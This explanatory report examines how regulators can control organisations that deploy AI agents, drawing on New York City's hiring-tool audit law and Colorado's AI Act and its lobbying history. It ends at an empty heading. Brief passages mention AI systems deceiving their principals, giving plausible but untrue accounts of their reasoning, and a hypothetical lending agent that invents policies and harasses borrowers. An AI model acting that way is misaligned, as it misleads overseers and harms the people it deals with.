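# Regulating organisations that use autonomous AI agents: the obstacles to democratic control

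## What a regulator needs in order to control an organisation that uses AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using software tools to act with little human supervision. A chatbot can explain a loan to a customer, while an agent can look up the customer's records, approve the loan, send the money and chase the repayments. Companies and public bodies increasingly give such work to agents, and governments have to work out how to keep control over the organisations that do so.

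Definitions of "AI agent" mostly agree. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) reserves the term for systems that can plan and carry out complex tasks "with only limited human involvement". *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a division of labour in which a person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means. This division makes such systems awkward for the law. For example, a lender can tell its agent to cut late payments by a tenth without deciding whom it should call, how often, or what it may offer them.

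The developer is the organisation that builds the AI model or system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work or service. One company can be both. EU law calls the developer the "provider", and Reed and colleagues call the deployer the "user".

### Democratic control

Democratic control of a deployer means that elected bodies make the rules, public authorities apply them, and people can challenge the results in court and in public debate. A company's own code of conduct does not meet that standard, however strict it is, because the company can rewrite it. Although Hadfield has ties to OpenAI and Clark to Anthropic, their paper *Regulatory Markets* (2023) argued that too much reliance on self-regulation fails to hold the producers and users of AI "accountable to democratic demands". They also thought that legislatures and regulators lacked the technical knowledge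 to turn what voters want into legal requirements.

Authorities can require a permit, a licence or a passed test before anyone uses an AI agent, or they can investigate, fine or sue after something has gone wrong. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told US senators in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable AI work, as Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* recounts. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, an early comparison of legislatures, agencies and courts, Scherer observed that legislatures and agencies are freer than courts to act before anyone is hurt, but wondered how often they do. Agents make both methods harder, because authorities have to predict what an agent will do before approving it and reconstruct what it did before punishing its deployer.

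In *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?*, Benedict (2025) writes that regulation also assumes authorities can identify who makes the decisions, compel them to obey, and do so within their own borders. His concern was anonymous organisations run entirely by AI. Ordinary organisations that use AI agents are much easier to reach. A licensed lender, for example, has a name, an address and directors whom a court can summon. It is harder to find out what the lender's agent has been doing.

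### Who knows what about a lender's agent

Take an invented consumer lender that buys an agent to approve small loans and collect the repayments.

The developer trained the model that the agent runs on. Its staff know how the model did in their tests and which mistakes it tends to make, perhaps inventing a company policy when it cannot find one. They do not know that a lender in another country now uses their model to collect debts.

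A software firm in between adapts the model for finance and connects it to credit records, a phone system and a payment service. Reed and colleagues note that firms in this position are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer, although they fit the model to the setting where harm occurs. The firm has only a partial account of the developer's findings and cannot foresee every use its customers will think of.

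The lender knows its borrowers, its lending policy and the target it gave the agent, but it may not know about the made-up policies. It could demand such information by contract, but Reed and colleagues expect commercial secrecy to make this difficult, and a buyer cannot easily ask for facts it does not know exist. Some risks also appear only when the parts are combined. For example, the model may pass its tests and the phone system may work, but the agent starts ringing people at work after the lender adds a repayment target.

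The borrower knows that she had eleven calls in a week, but she may not know that software made them, who built it, or whether it treats other borrowers the same way. Kolt discusses one proposal that would help her a little, an identifier that shows when an AI agent has taken part in an activity.

### What the deployer does not know about its own agent

Information asymmetry exists when one party to a relationship knows much more than the other. It is central to what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which one person (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent), who knows more about the job and may want something different. Kolt applies this analysis to AI agents without claiming that they are agents in the legal sense. The leading American restatement of the law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The comparison is still useful because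 it shows where the person who delegates is vulnerable.

Before a lender deploys a general-purpose agent, it cannot be sure how the agent will treat a borrower who has just lost her job, just as an employer cannot be sure how good a job candidate is. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop, which lost money. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. These trials date from 2025, so the losses are a poor guide to what agents can do now. The gap between the two offices still matters for any deployer, because a good record in one did not carry over to the other.

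The problem continues after the work is done. The lender sees repayments rise, but cannot tell from that figure alone whether the agent offered people sensible instalments or frightened them. Closer checking costs more the faster the agent works. If the agent handles 3,000 accounts a day and a supervisor can properly review 60, checking everything takes 50 supervisors, and the lender probably bought the agent to avoid paying them. Kolt sees promise in using other AI agents as monitors, but also danger, because they can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch.

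However, as Kolt grants, an AI agent can keep a detailed record of everything it does, which no human employee will, and developers can read its intermediate reasoning and run experiments on it. Reed and colleagues trust the reasoning less, because they say a model that has to explain itself will produce a plausible account that need not be true. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) goes further and treats deception by AI systems as widening the gap between agent and principal. For the lender, then, a log of the calls the agent made and the money it moved is more useful than the agent's own account of its reasons.

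Kolt argues by analogy and does not measure how little deployers can see. Practitioners do report problems, though. NIST, the US standards agency, held three workshops with them in 2025, reviewed the research, and catalogued gaps and barriers in monitoring AI systems after release.

### What the regulator does not know about the deployer

The regulator faces a second information asymmetry, on top of the lender's incomplete knowledge of its agent. The lender at least has the settings, call logs, complaints and its own test results. The regulator has none of these until the lender hands them over or an inspector asks for them.

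An inspector can ask only about agents she suspects exist. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes how a regulator can get stuck when a company uses a system only internally, because the regulator needs facts about the system to show that the law applies but cannot demand those facts until the law applies. The lender's agent is easier to spot because borrowers deal with it, but learning what is normal across an industry still takes a long time. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the relevant knowledge is usually spread across many firms, and some of it may be latent.

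Reports are of limited use because agents change. If the lender files an accurate description of its agent in January, then lets the agent negotiate settlements in March, the description is no longer correct. Gardhouse and colleagues therefore want regulators to rely less on one-off reports and to monitor continuously how agents behave in use.

Elected politicians are even further from the AI agent. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) explains that staff on US congressional committees have too little time, cannot match the specialists in the agencies they oversee, and rely on records that those agencies mostly control. The lender sees part of what its agent does, the regulator sees part of what the lender sees, and the legislature sees what the regulator writes down. Democratic control depends on every one of these steps, so a gap at any step weakens the control of everyone above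 it.

### Why a firm may prefer not to look

Reed and colleagues point out that a lender has a reason to avoid the obvious remedy of watching its agent more closely, because what it finds can be used to prove its responsibility. Suppose one of the lender's analysts goes through the call logs and finds that the agent presses borrowers with foreign names harder than others. The lender could plausibly have pleaded ignorance before, but now a dated file shows that it knew and had to step in. In an example from Reed and colleagues, bias found while monitoring for the UK's financial regulator could put a firm in breach of financial rules, data protection law and the EU's AI Act at once. They write that firms "will naturally prefer ignorance" when knowledge comes too late to prevent the harm but early enough to prove responsibility.

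Microsoft, which sells AI services to regulated firms of this kind, funds the project behind this paper. The paper states that the views are the authors' own. Despite the funding, I don't think the paper is a plea for lighter liability, since its main proposal is to bring developers and other suppliers within the reach of regulation, which would mean more duties for companies like Microsoft. Its argument is about firms' incentives, and it does not establish how many firms act on them.

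There is a precedent in cybersecurity. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that after computer break-ins, insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and bury the investigators' findings so that they cannot be used as evidence of negligence.

A court can still hold such a firm responsible under the doctrine of wilful blindness if the firm was aware that something was very probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) gives the example of a firm whose compliance officer could search the transaction logs for suspicious patterns with one simple query, but the firm chooses not to run it. Our lender would risk liability under this doctrine if it had built such a search and then switched it off. If it had never built one, a claimant would have to argue negligence or a failure to set up reasonable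 systems instead.

Regulators can give firms more reason to monitor their agents and report breaches. They can make monitoring a duty, as the EU's AI Act does for deployers of high-risk systems, so that a missing log is itself a breach. They can also be more lenient with firms that report themselves. Reed and colleagues note that the UK's data protection authority tells firms it will take self-reporting into account when deciding how to respond.

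### Six needs

The lender's case suggests that a regulator needs six things. The same six come up in real attempts at control, from New York City's law on hiring software to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

1. To know who uses which agents, and for what.
2. A law that covers the conduct.
3. A view of what the agent did, from records that the deployer cannot quietly edit or drop.
4. Staff able to judge what they see.
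5. Power to act in time.
6. Rules that survive political pressure.

The law can fail to cover what an agent does. If a statute forbids a debt collector to "knowingly" mislead a borrower, and an agent misleads her without anyone at the lender being aware of it, the case falls within the statute's purpose but may fall outside its wording. Such legal gaps keep opening because technology changes faster than the rules and institutions meant to govern it, which is known as the pacing problem. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024, before agents were in widespread use. Guidance lags too, and according to Reed and colleagues, the UK data protection authority's guidance on AI in July 2026 still dealt only with systems older than generative AI.

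Most of the other needs are parts of institutional capacity, meaning the legal powers, staff, skills, money, information and political backing that a public body needs to do its job. Legal powers are the easiest of these to see, but *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of misinformation laws around the world, concludes that formal powers do not by themselves show that a state can enforce anything. In South Korea, the number of people apprehended rose in 2024, when the police set up a dedicated task force. The law changed in the same period, so nobody can yet separate the effect of the task force from that of the new rules.

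Technical skills and enforcement powers also tend to belong to different bodies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 144 bodies with some role in governing AI, of which nine were dedicated AI regulators. None of the safety or evaluation institutes it found had enforcement powers. Some of this separation may be deliberate, according to the study. Even so, the people who can test the agent would not work for the lender's regulator, and hiring them away is expensive. Gardhouse and colleagues put base pay for senior technical staff at the UK's AI Security Institute at $126,000 to $175,000, against $241,000 to $422,000 in the European offices of the leading AI companies.

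Whether a regulator can act in time depends on its powers as much as its speed. At 3,000 accounts a day, the lender's agent handles about 90,000 a month, and an investigation can easily take longer than that. A fine at the end punishes the lender but does nothing for the people the agent called in the meantime, who would have been helped by an order to suspend it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists authority to restrict a system's use alongside sanctions, and includes late reports and incomplete data among the ways oversight fails.

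Political pressure can undo all of this after the law has passed. Scherer observed that money buys influence in every forum, through lobbying in legislatures and agencies and through better lawyers and experts in court. Regulatory capture is the extreme case, where a regulator or legislature comes to serve the industry it governs at the public's expense. This can happen without bribes, because firms offer regulators expertise, and *Law Proofing the Future* cites research showing how that expertise comes mixed with self-interest. An authority that cannot afford its own engineers has to ask the lender's engineers how the agent works, and the lender has a stake in which new rules their answers lead to.

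## New York City's law on automated hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to have their automated hiring tools tested for bias. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers use the tools to score or rank job applicants and then decide what to do with the score, so the tools are not AI agents. The law is still relevant to regulating agents because it places duties on the organisations that deploy the tools, and because researchers and state auditors have measured what happened after it took effect.

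The City Council passed the law in late 2021 and left the details to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). The department proposed one version of its rule in September 2022 and another that December, and held a hearing on each before issuing the final rule (DCWP, 2023). Employers who use a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it at least once a year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates in the city that the tool will assess them. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

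The auditor compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. If the tool passes 30% of men and 21% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 21 divided by 30, or 0.7. Under a rule of thumb from US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. However, a rejected applicant's lawyer could use the published figure in a discrimination case.

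### The employer decides whether the law applies

The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring and promotion. Under DCWP's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses the score to overrule a conclusion reached another way, including by a person.

An applicant could be assessed by the same software at two employers and have the protection of an audit at only one. The law applies if one employer gives the software's score 40% of the weight and the interview and experience 30% each. It does not apply if the other gives the score 30% and the interview 40%, and never uses the score to overrule anyone.

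Each employer makes this judgement about itself, much as firms can classify their own systems under the EU's AI Act. *Null Compliance* notes that the law offers no formal way to challenge an employer's judgement. The journalist Hilke Schellmann told Columbia News Service, in *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), that many employers avoid the law by claiming some human involvement. Under the rules, human involvement alone does not exempt an employer, because the score can still carry the most weight. Applicants cannot check how much weight it carries, since that requires looking inside the firm.

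This test would be easier to apply to an AI agent that rejects applicants by itself, because the agent clearly replaces human judgement. But the rules refer to a "simplified output", such as a score, tag or ranking. If an agent interviews applicants and books second meetings with the ones it prefers, its deployer could argue that the agent never produced such an output. This would be a legal gap, because the rules are written for tools that give a person a result to read.

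### Searching 391 employers' websites

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University looked for the audits and notices that the law requires. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a longer list, mostly of firms that had hired Cornell graduates. After an hour of training, the students searched each employer's website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed for up to 30 minutes, as a determined job-seeker might.

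The students found 18 audits and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. The 267 employers with open jobs in New York City accounted for 14 of the audits and 12 of the notices. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, then emailed the employers and found two audits that the students had missed. The sample leans towards professional jobs, so it provides little evidence about hiring in shops or warehouses. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

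*Null Compliance* lists seven possible reasons for a missing document, so an audit rate of 5% does not necessarily mean mass disobedience. Some reasons are innocent: the employer may use no such tool, may have correctly concluded that its tool falls outside the law, or may have sent its notices by email. Others are breaches, for instance if the employer has never heard of the law, or has paid for an audit and decided to hide the result. The paper uses the term "null compliance" because nobody without access to the firm can tell a breach from an exemption.

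This also means that no one can calculate a compliance rate, because only the employers know whether the law covers their tools. The 18 published audits would amount to 90% compliance if the law covered tools at 20 of the 391 employers, but only 9% if it covered tools at 200.

Some evidence suggests that employers with missing audits may not have been breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the other three said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. That employer would appear in the figures as a missing audit, although the law had changed its behaviour. However, 26 replies out of 391 is a small share, and a firm that was breaking the law had little reason to reply and admit it.

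Of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8. The audited tools may be that fair, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. These accounts concern unnamed clients, so they cannot show how common the practice is. The researchers found one employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two demographic groups. They could not establish why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool.

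DCWP's rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because small samples give unreliable ratios. Employers omitted about a fifth of the ratios in published audits for this reason, most of them for indigenous groups.

### The state checks the city's work

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies DCWP had reviewed, all of which Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified as publishing audits.

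DCWP had found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential ones, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. The staff called these problems potential because they had not proved any breach. Both teams looked at the same companies, and the employers had published these documents, so the employers' secrecy cannot explain most of the difference.

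Lack of expertise may partly explain the weak enforcement. In testimony to the City Council on another bill, DCWP said that it was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence". The city had experts elsewhere, but according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had neither consulted the city's technology office when judging possible violations nor used its own enforcement workbook. Hiring more people would not by itself have fixed either problem.

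### What a breach costs

A fine deters a firm only to the extent that the firm expects to pay it. A simple estimate of the expected fine is its amount multiplied by the chance that the agency detects the breach.

If the 17 potential problems were real breaches and included the one DCWP found, its detection rate was 1 in 17, or about 6%. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 over a full year. At that detection rate, the expected fine is about $88 a day, or $32,200 a year. At the minimum fine of $500 a day, it is about $10,700 a year.

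An employer whose audit shows an impact ratio of 0.6 may save money by not publishing it. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that screened out older applicants. Local Law 144's audits do not cover age, but the settlement gives an idea of how much a discrimination claim could cost. If publishing the audit raised the chance of a claim that size by nine percentage points, the expected cost would be about $32,900, slightly more than the expected fine for hiding it, so a firm that cared only about money would hide the audit.

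The estimate is probably too high for most firms. It assumes that every detected breach leads to a year of maximum fines, but Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP has rarely taken enforcement action. It is also based on companies that had published something for the agency to read. Nobody has measured the detection rate among firms that published nothing, but it is likely to be lower because DCWP has no document to start from.

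*Null Compliance* notes that the law does not say whether a violation means one tool, one vacancy or one applicant, so the expected cost of breaking it could be much higher. If each applicant counted as a violation and a firm screened 100 a day, the maximum fine would be $150,000 a day, and even a 1 in 17 chance of detection would make the expected cost about $8,800 a day.

The city could also raise the expected cost without changing the law, by detecting more breaches. If DCWP detected half of all breaches, the expected cost would rise from $32,200 to about $274,000. To get the same effect from fines alone, the city would have to raise the maximum from $1,500 to $12,750 a day.

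### Waiting for complaints

DCWP usually acted only after someone had reported an employer. Its public page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, invites people to report employers that used a tool without an audit, a published summary or the required notices. An applicant can report these violations only if she knows a tool assessed her. The notice should tell her, but an employer that ignores the law may not send one. Schellmann says job-seekers "are none the wiser" when a rejection arrives.

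By September 2024, more than a year after enforcement began, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had received no complaints, a spokesperson told Columbia News Service. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's public hotline, with questions about automated hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to send the complaint to the employer she was complaining about. The law gives applicants no right to sue under it, so they depend on DCWP to enforce it.

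Sources disagree about whether DCWP could have done more on its own initiative. *Null Compliance* says that the law gives the agency no proactive power to investigate or demand documents. Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's view that the law allows proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely used it. Both can be partly right. The agency could read public websites without waiting for a complaint, since it reviewed 32 companies that way. But to test a claim of exemption, an inspector would need to make the employer reveal how much weight its recruiters give to a score, and DCWP may not have the power to do that.

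*Null Compliance* proposes removing the need for that inspection. The law could cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result, and employers could file their audits in one public register. A missing audit would then be much easier to identify as a breach. However, employers would lose one reason to rely less on the software, because they would need the same audit however much the score influenced their decisions.

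### The city's reply and enforcement in 2026

DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first claim is weak. DCWP found one problem where others found 17, and its hotline loses most callers, so it would see little evidence whether or not non-compliance was widespread.

DCWP accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office, and use interviews, demonstrations of the tools and system documents in its investigations. Those methods could show how an employer actually uses a score. But DCWP declined to research why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding breaches without complaints, or to investigate fully all the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found. An employer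 that publishes a flawed audit may therefore face closer inspection than one that publishes nothing.

The agency has since become much more forceful. *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes the first ten months under DCWP's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Mayor Zohran Mamdani plans to add 71 posts to the agency's staff of 450. A new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists helps build cases. In October DCWP proposed a rule that would stop firms from escaping liability under the city's consumer-protection laws by blaming their technology.

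WilmerHale lists Local Law 144 among the laws that DCWP enforces, but describes no cases brought under it. The largest case it describes is a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over the pay of more than 260,000 workers. Delivery workers can see when their pay is late or missing, and the settlement lets them send details of their trips directly to the agency, but rejected job applicants have no comparable evidence to send.

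In October 2026 the City Council was also considering a bill to reward people who report breaches of the city's AI rules. According to Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat*, they could receive 25% of any money the city recovered. That might produce more complaints from employees who know how their firm uses its software. It would help applicants less, because they would still have to find out that a tool had assessed them.

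## Colorado's law on organisations that use AI, and the lobbying over it

The Colorado AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, never took effect. It was much wider than New York City's law on hiring tools, which did take effect but which the city barely enforced. Colorado's legislature approved the act in May 2024, postponed it in August 2025 and replaced it in May 2026, less than seven weeks before its new start date. The senator who sponsored it blames the technology industry's money for its failure. Businesses called it unworkable, and the US government also challenged it in court before it was replaced.

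### What the 2024 law required

The act covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about someone's job, loan, home, health care, insurance or education. Developers and deployers both had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, according to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Algorithmic discrimination meant unlawful treatment or effects that put a person or group at a disadvantage.

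The law would have presumed that a deployer had taken reasonable care if it followed a list of steps. To qualify, the invented lender whose agent approves small loans would have had to run a risk management programme, write an impact assessment of the agent, and check every year that the agent was not discriminating. It would also have had to tell borrowers about the agent, let them correct their data, and offer a human appeal against a refusal where technically feasible. If it discovered discrimination, it would have had 90 days to tell the state attorney general.

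The yearly review countered firms' temptation not to look for problems. The act also gave a defence to firms that followed a recognised risk framework and found and fixed their own violations.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) also avoided a weakness in New York's rules. It counted any AI-generated content, prediction or recommendation as a substantial factor if a firm used it as a basis for the decision. An employer that gives a score 30% of the weight, and so escapes New York's audit, would have come under Colorado's act. As in New York, though, people could not sue under the law. Only the attorney general could enforce it.

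### From signature to replacement

Senator Robert Rodriguez introduced the bill on 10 April 2024, and by 8 May the Senate had passed it 23 to 11 and the House 41 to 22. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May, but with reservations about its effect on a young industry, according to Colorado Politics' *AI's rapid growth spurs regulatory reaction in Colorado* (2026). The law's start date of 1 February 2026 left more than 20 months to change it.

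Industry groups had drafted amendments by that December. *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024), a joint draft by the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet, and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, redefined algorithmic discrimination as a violation of existing anti-discrimination law. BSA (2024), a software industry association, supplied its own marked-up copy of the act.

The legislature could not agree on changes in its regular 2025 session, so Polis called a special session in August. Bzdek's newspaper column *The big winner of the special session* (2025) recounts that Rodriguez proposed making developers and deployers liable for harm and discrimination, then negotiated a series of compromises that collapsed within hours. Rodriguez said that business, consumer advocates, labour and educators had come together, "but big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability".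 Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* reports that he withdrew the liability amendment too late to save the deal. Legislators instead delayed the law's start date by five months, to 30 June 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated* (2025) describes the delay as time to consider larger changes.

Polis then gave the job to a work group of industry representatives, consumer advocates, hospitals, school districts and technology companies. While the group negotiated, the federal government moved against the law. In December 2025 the White House ordered the US attorney general to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department filed its own complaint on 24 April. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026) reports that the department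 argued the act forced companies to speak and made them treat people according to race and sex.

No judge ruled on those arguments. Colorado and xAI agreed to a court order under which xAI would ask for an injunction only after the state had finished writing the rules for this law or any replacement. The attorney general would not enforce the act until two weeks after a ruling on that request.

The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, reached the legislature on 1 May 2026, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House.

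### Which duties survived

The new act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It speaks of "automated decision-making technology" and avoids the term "artificial intelligence".

| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | Gone; existing anti-discrimination law still applies |
| Risk management programme | Deployers | Gone |
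| Impact assessment and yearly review | Deployers | Gone |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days | Developers and deployers | Gone |
| Publish a summary of high-risk systems and how the firm manages their risks | Developers and deployers | Gone |
| Give deployers information about the system | Developers | Survives, with notice of important updates |
| Tell people before the decision | Deployers | Survives; a prominent public notice is enough |
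| Explain an adverse decision | Deployers | Survives, with a 30-day deadline |
| Let people correct wrong personal data | Deployers | Survives |
| Offer a human appeal | Deployers, if technically feasible | Survives, if "commercially reasonable" |
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI | Anyone whose AI interacts with consumers | Gone from this act; a separate 2026 act covers chatbots |

The replacement is stronger in a few respects. It has no exemption for small businesses (National Law Review, *Colorado's SB 26-189*, 2026), and it drops conditional exemptions for some federally regulated firms (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*, 2026). The human reviewer must have training and the authority to overrule the software, and must not simply default to its output. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) also cancels contract terms that would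 let a developer or deployer shift the cost of its own discriminatory acts onto the other.

The new act clearly covers the lender's agent when it refuses loans, because the definition includes technology that makes a lending decision by itself. The act may not cover the agent's debt collection, because eleven phone calls in a week are not obviously a decision about access to credit, and the act excludes customer service triage, the communication of decisions and fraud prevention. A borrower harassed by the agent would probably have to rely on older consumer law.

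The lender also does not have to test anything. A borrower will learn that software influenced her refusal, and she can ask a person to reconsider it, but neither step would show whether the agent refuses women twice as often as men. Finding that out takes figures on many borrowers, which the yearly review would have made the lender examine. Rodriguez himself told a committee that the bill was "whittled down to no testing, no requirements".

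The enforcement terms give a lender a reason not to check its agent for violations. Until 2030 the attorney general must give a firm 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if a fix is possible. The lender's agent could process 180,000 accounts in that time. The attorney general can skip the grace period if the firm violated the act knowingly or repeatedly, so a lender that checked its agent, found a breach and carried on is worse off than one that never checked.

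The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need another 0.4 of a post, or two days' work a week. The act will be in force for only half of that budget year, and the department has other consumer protection staff. The addition is still very small compared with New York's new 36-person technical division. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation, but imposing them depends on having staff to find violations.

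### Who lobbied, and what they got

Lobbyists in Colorado register the bill they are working on, their client and the client's position. FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the registrations for the 2024 act. The US Chamber of Commerce, the Denver Metro Chamber and the Consumer Technology Association opposed the bill. Google, Microsoft, Salesforce and Uber wanted to amend it, as did many organisations that would mostly have been deployers, including banks, hospitals, airlines and estate agents. Consumer Reports supported it, but almost every other client that took a side wanted to change the bill or stop it.

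Labour unions at first opposed the bill, as the chambers of commerce did. The Colorado AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, registered its opposition on 12 April, changed its position to "amending" on 4 May and was only monitoring the bill by 6 May. The Teamsters and a teachers' union softened their positions in much the same way. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024) records that the AFL-CIO and a speaker for the Alphabet Workers Union testified against the bill at a House hearing on 4 May, on the same panel as the Denver Metro Chamber. The chamber had already opposed the bill in the Senate on behalf of more than 1,000 businesses (Modugno, *SB24-205 Opposition Testimony*, 2024). The hearing summary lists positions but not reasons, and the unions and the chamber probably had different ones. A group's reasons can't be inferred from the label "amending" either, because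 both Google and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Colorado used it.

The sides had shifted by the replacement's first Senate hearing, on 5 May 2026, where no one spoke against it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) records support from the ACLU of Colorado, a disability rights coalition, the state's largest teachers' union, the hospital association and the Colorado Technology Association. Consumer Reports, which had backed the 2024 act, asked for amendments, as did a communications workers' union local, the workers' rights group Towards Justice and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce.

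Business got much of what it had asked for. The technology groups had wanted existing law to define discrimination, and the new act has no separate duty on discrimination. In 2025 the large technology companies had objected to liability. The new act makes a developer liable in discrimination cases only for uses it intended, marketed or contracted for, and divides liability between developer and deployer according to each one's share of the fault. Firms also gained 11 months, as the start date moved from February 2026 to January 2027.

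The work group's draft gave firms up to 90 days to correct a violation, but Rodriguez cut this to 60 and made the right expire in 2030, calling the original a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Adam Burrows of the venture capital firm Range Ventures objected in Colorado Politics' *Colorado lawmakers advance rewrite of 2024 law to regulate artificial intelligence* (2026) that start-ups founded later would need the same grace period. Before the 2025 special session, IAPP's *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session* reported a prediction that consumer groups would give up the right to appeal, accept a weaker duty of care and drop the reports to the attorney general. They lost the duty of care and the reports, but kept human review.

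The lobbying continued after the vote because the attorney general still had to write the rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for a 12-month delay after the final rules and a narrower presumption about when software "materially influences" a decision. He had been one of the Chamber's registered lobbyists against the 2024 bill. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar pressure from technology and banking groups. The wording of the presumption matters because New York's employers can escape their law on the same point. The state has offered to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", and Jones Walker (2026) warns in *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* that the xAI order may determine when enforcement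 can start.

Rodriguez told the Senate committee that the money spent on the issue could have built a new wing of the Capitol. Westword's *"Massive Amounts of Money" Doomed Colorado's Landmark 2024 AI Law, Says Sponsor* (2026) quotes him at length, but he gave no figures. The registrations show who hired lobbyists and when, which is weaker evidence than a record of spending.

### The routes of influence

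For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a study of how AI companies shape American policy, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts from universities, government and civil society. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning they followed a common outline but left room for follow-up questions. The study counts a result as regulatory capture only if both the policy goes against the public interest and industry influence brought it about.

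Fifteen of the 17 experts described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers discuss and which solutions seem normal. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy to legislators. Ten described influence through academic research, for example by funding it. Nine described information management, in which companies control what officials see.

Several of these routes are visible in Colorado. The registrations record advocacy. The work group looks like agenda-setting, since Polis convened it on the Colorado Chamber's recommendation and its meetings were not fully public. Rodriguez estimated that 98% of the bill came from the group's draft, and the main dispute left for the legislature was over the grace period. On information, Crenshaw fairly complains that the state has published no analysis of what its rules would cost, but the companies hold most of the figures that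 such an analysis would need.

Wei and colleagues also list procedural obstruction, such as a company filing lawsuits to prevent enforcement. The xAI case fits that description, but a company that sincerely thought the act was unconstitutional would have filed the same lawsuit.

Interviews like these are good at finding routes that an outsider would not think to look for, but they cannot measure how often companies use each route or whether it changed any particular law. The figure of 15 out of 17 counts the experts who raised agenda-setting, which may simply be the easiest kind of influence to notice. None of the interviewees came from industry, so none had reason to defend it. The study also concerns general-purpose AI, whereas many of the lobbyists in Colorado worked for banks, insurers and hospitals that wanted to use AI in their own decisions.

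### Pressure from Washington

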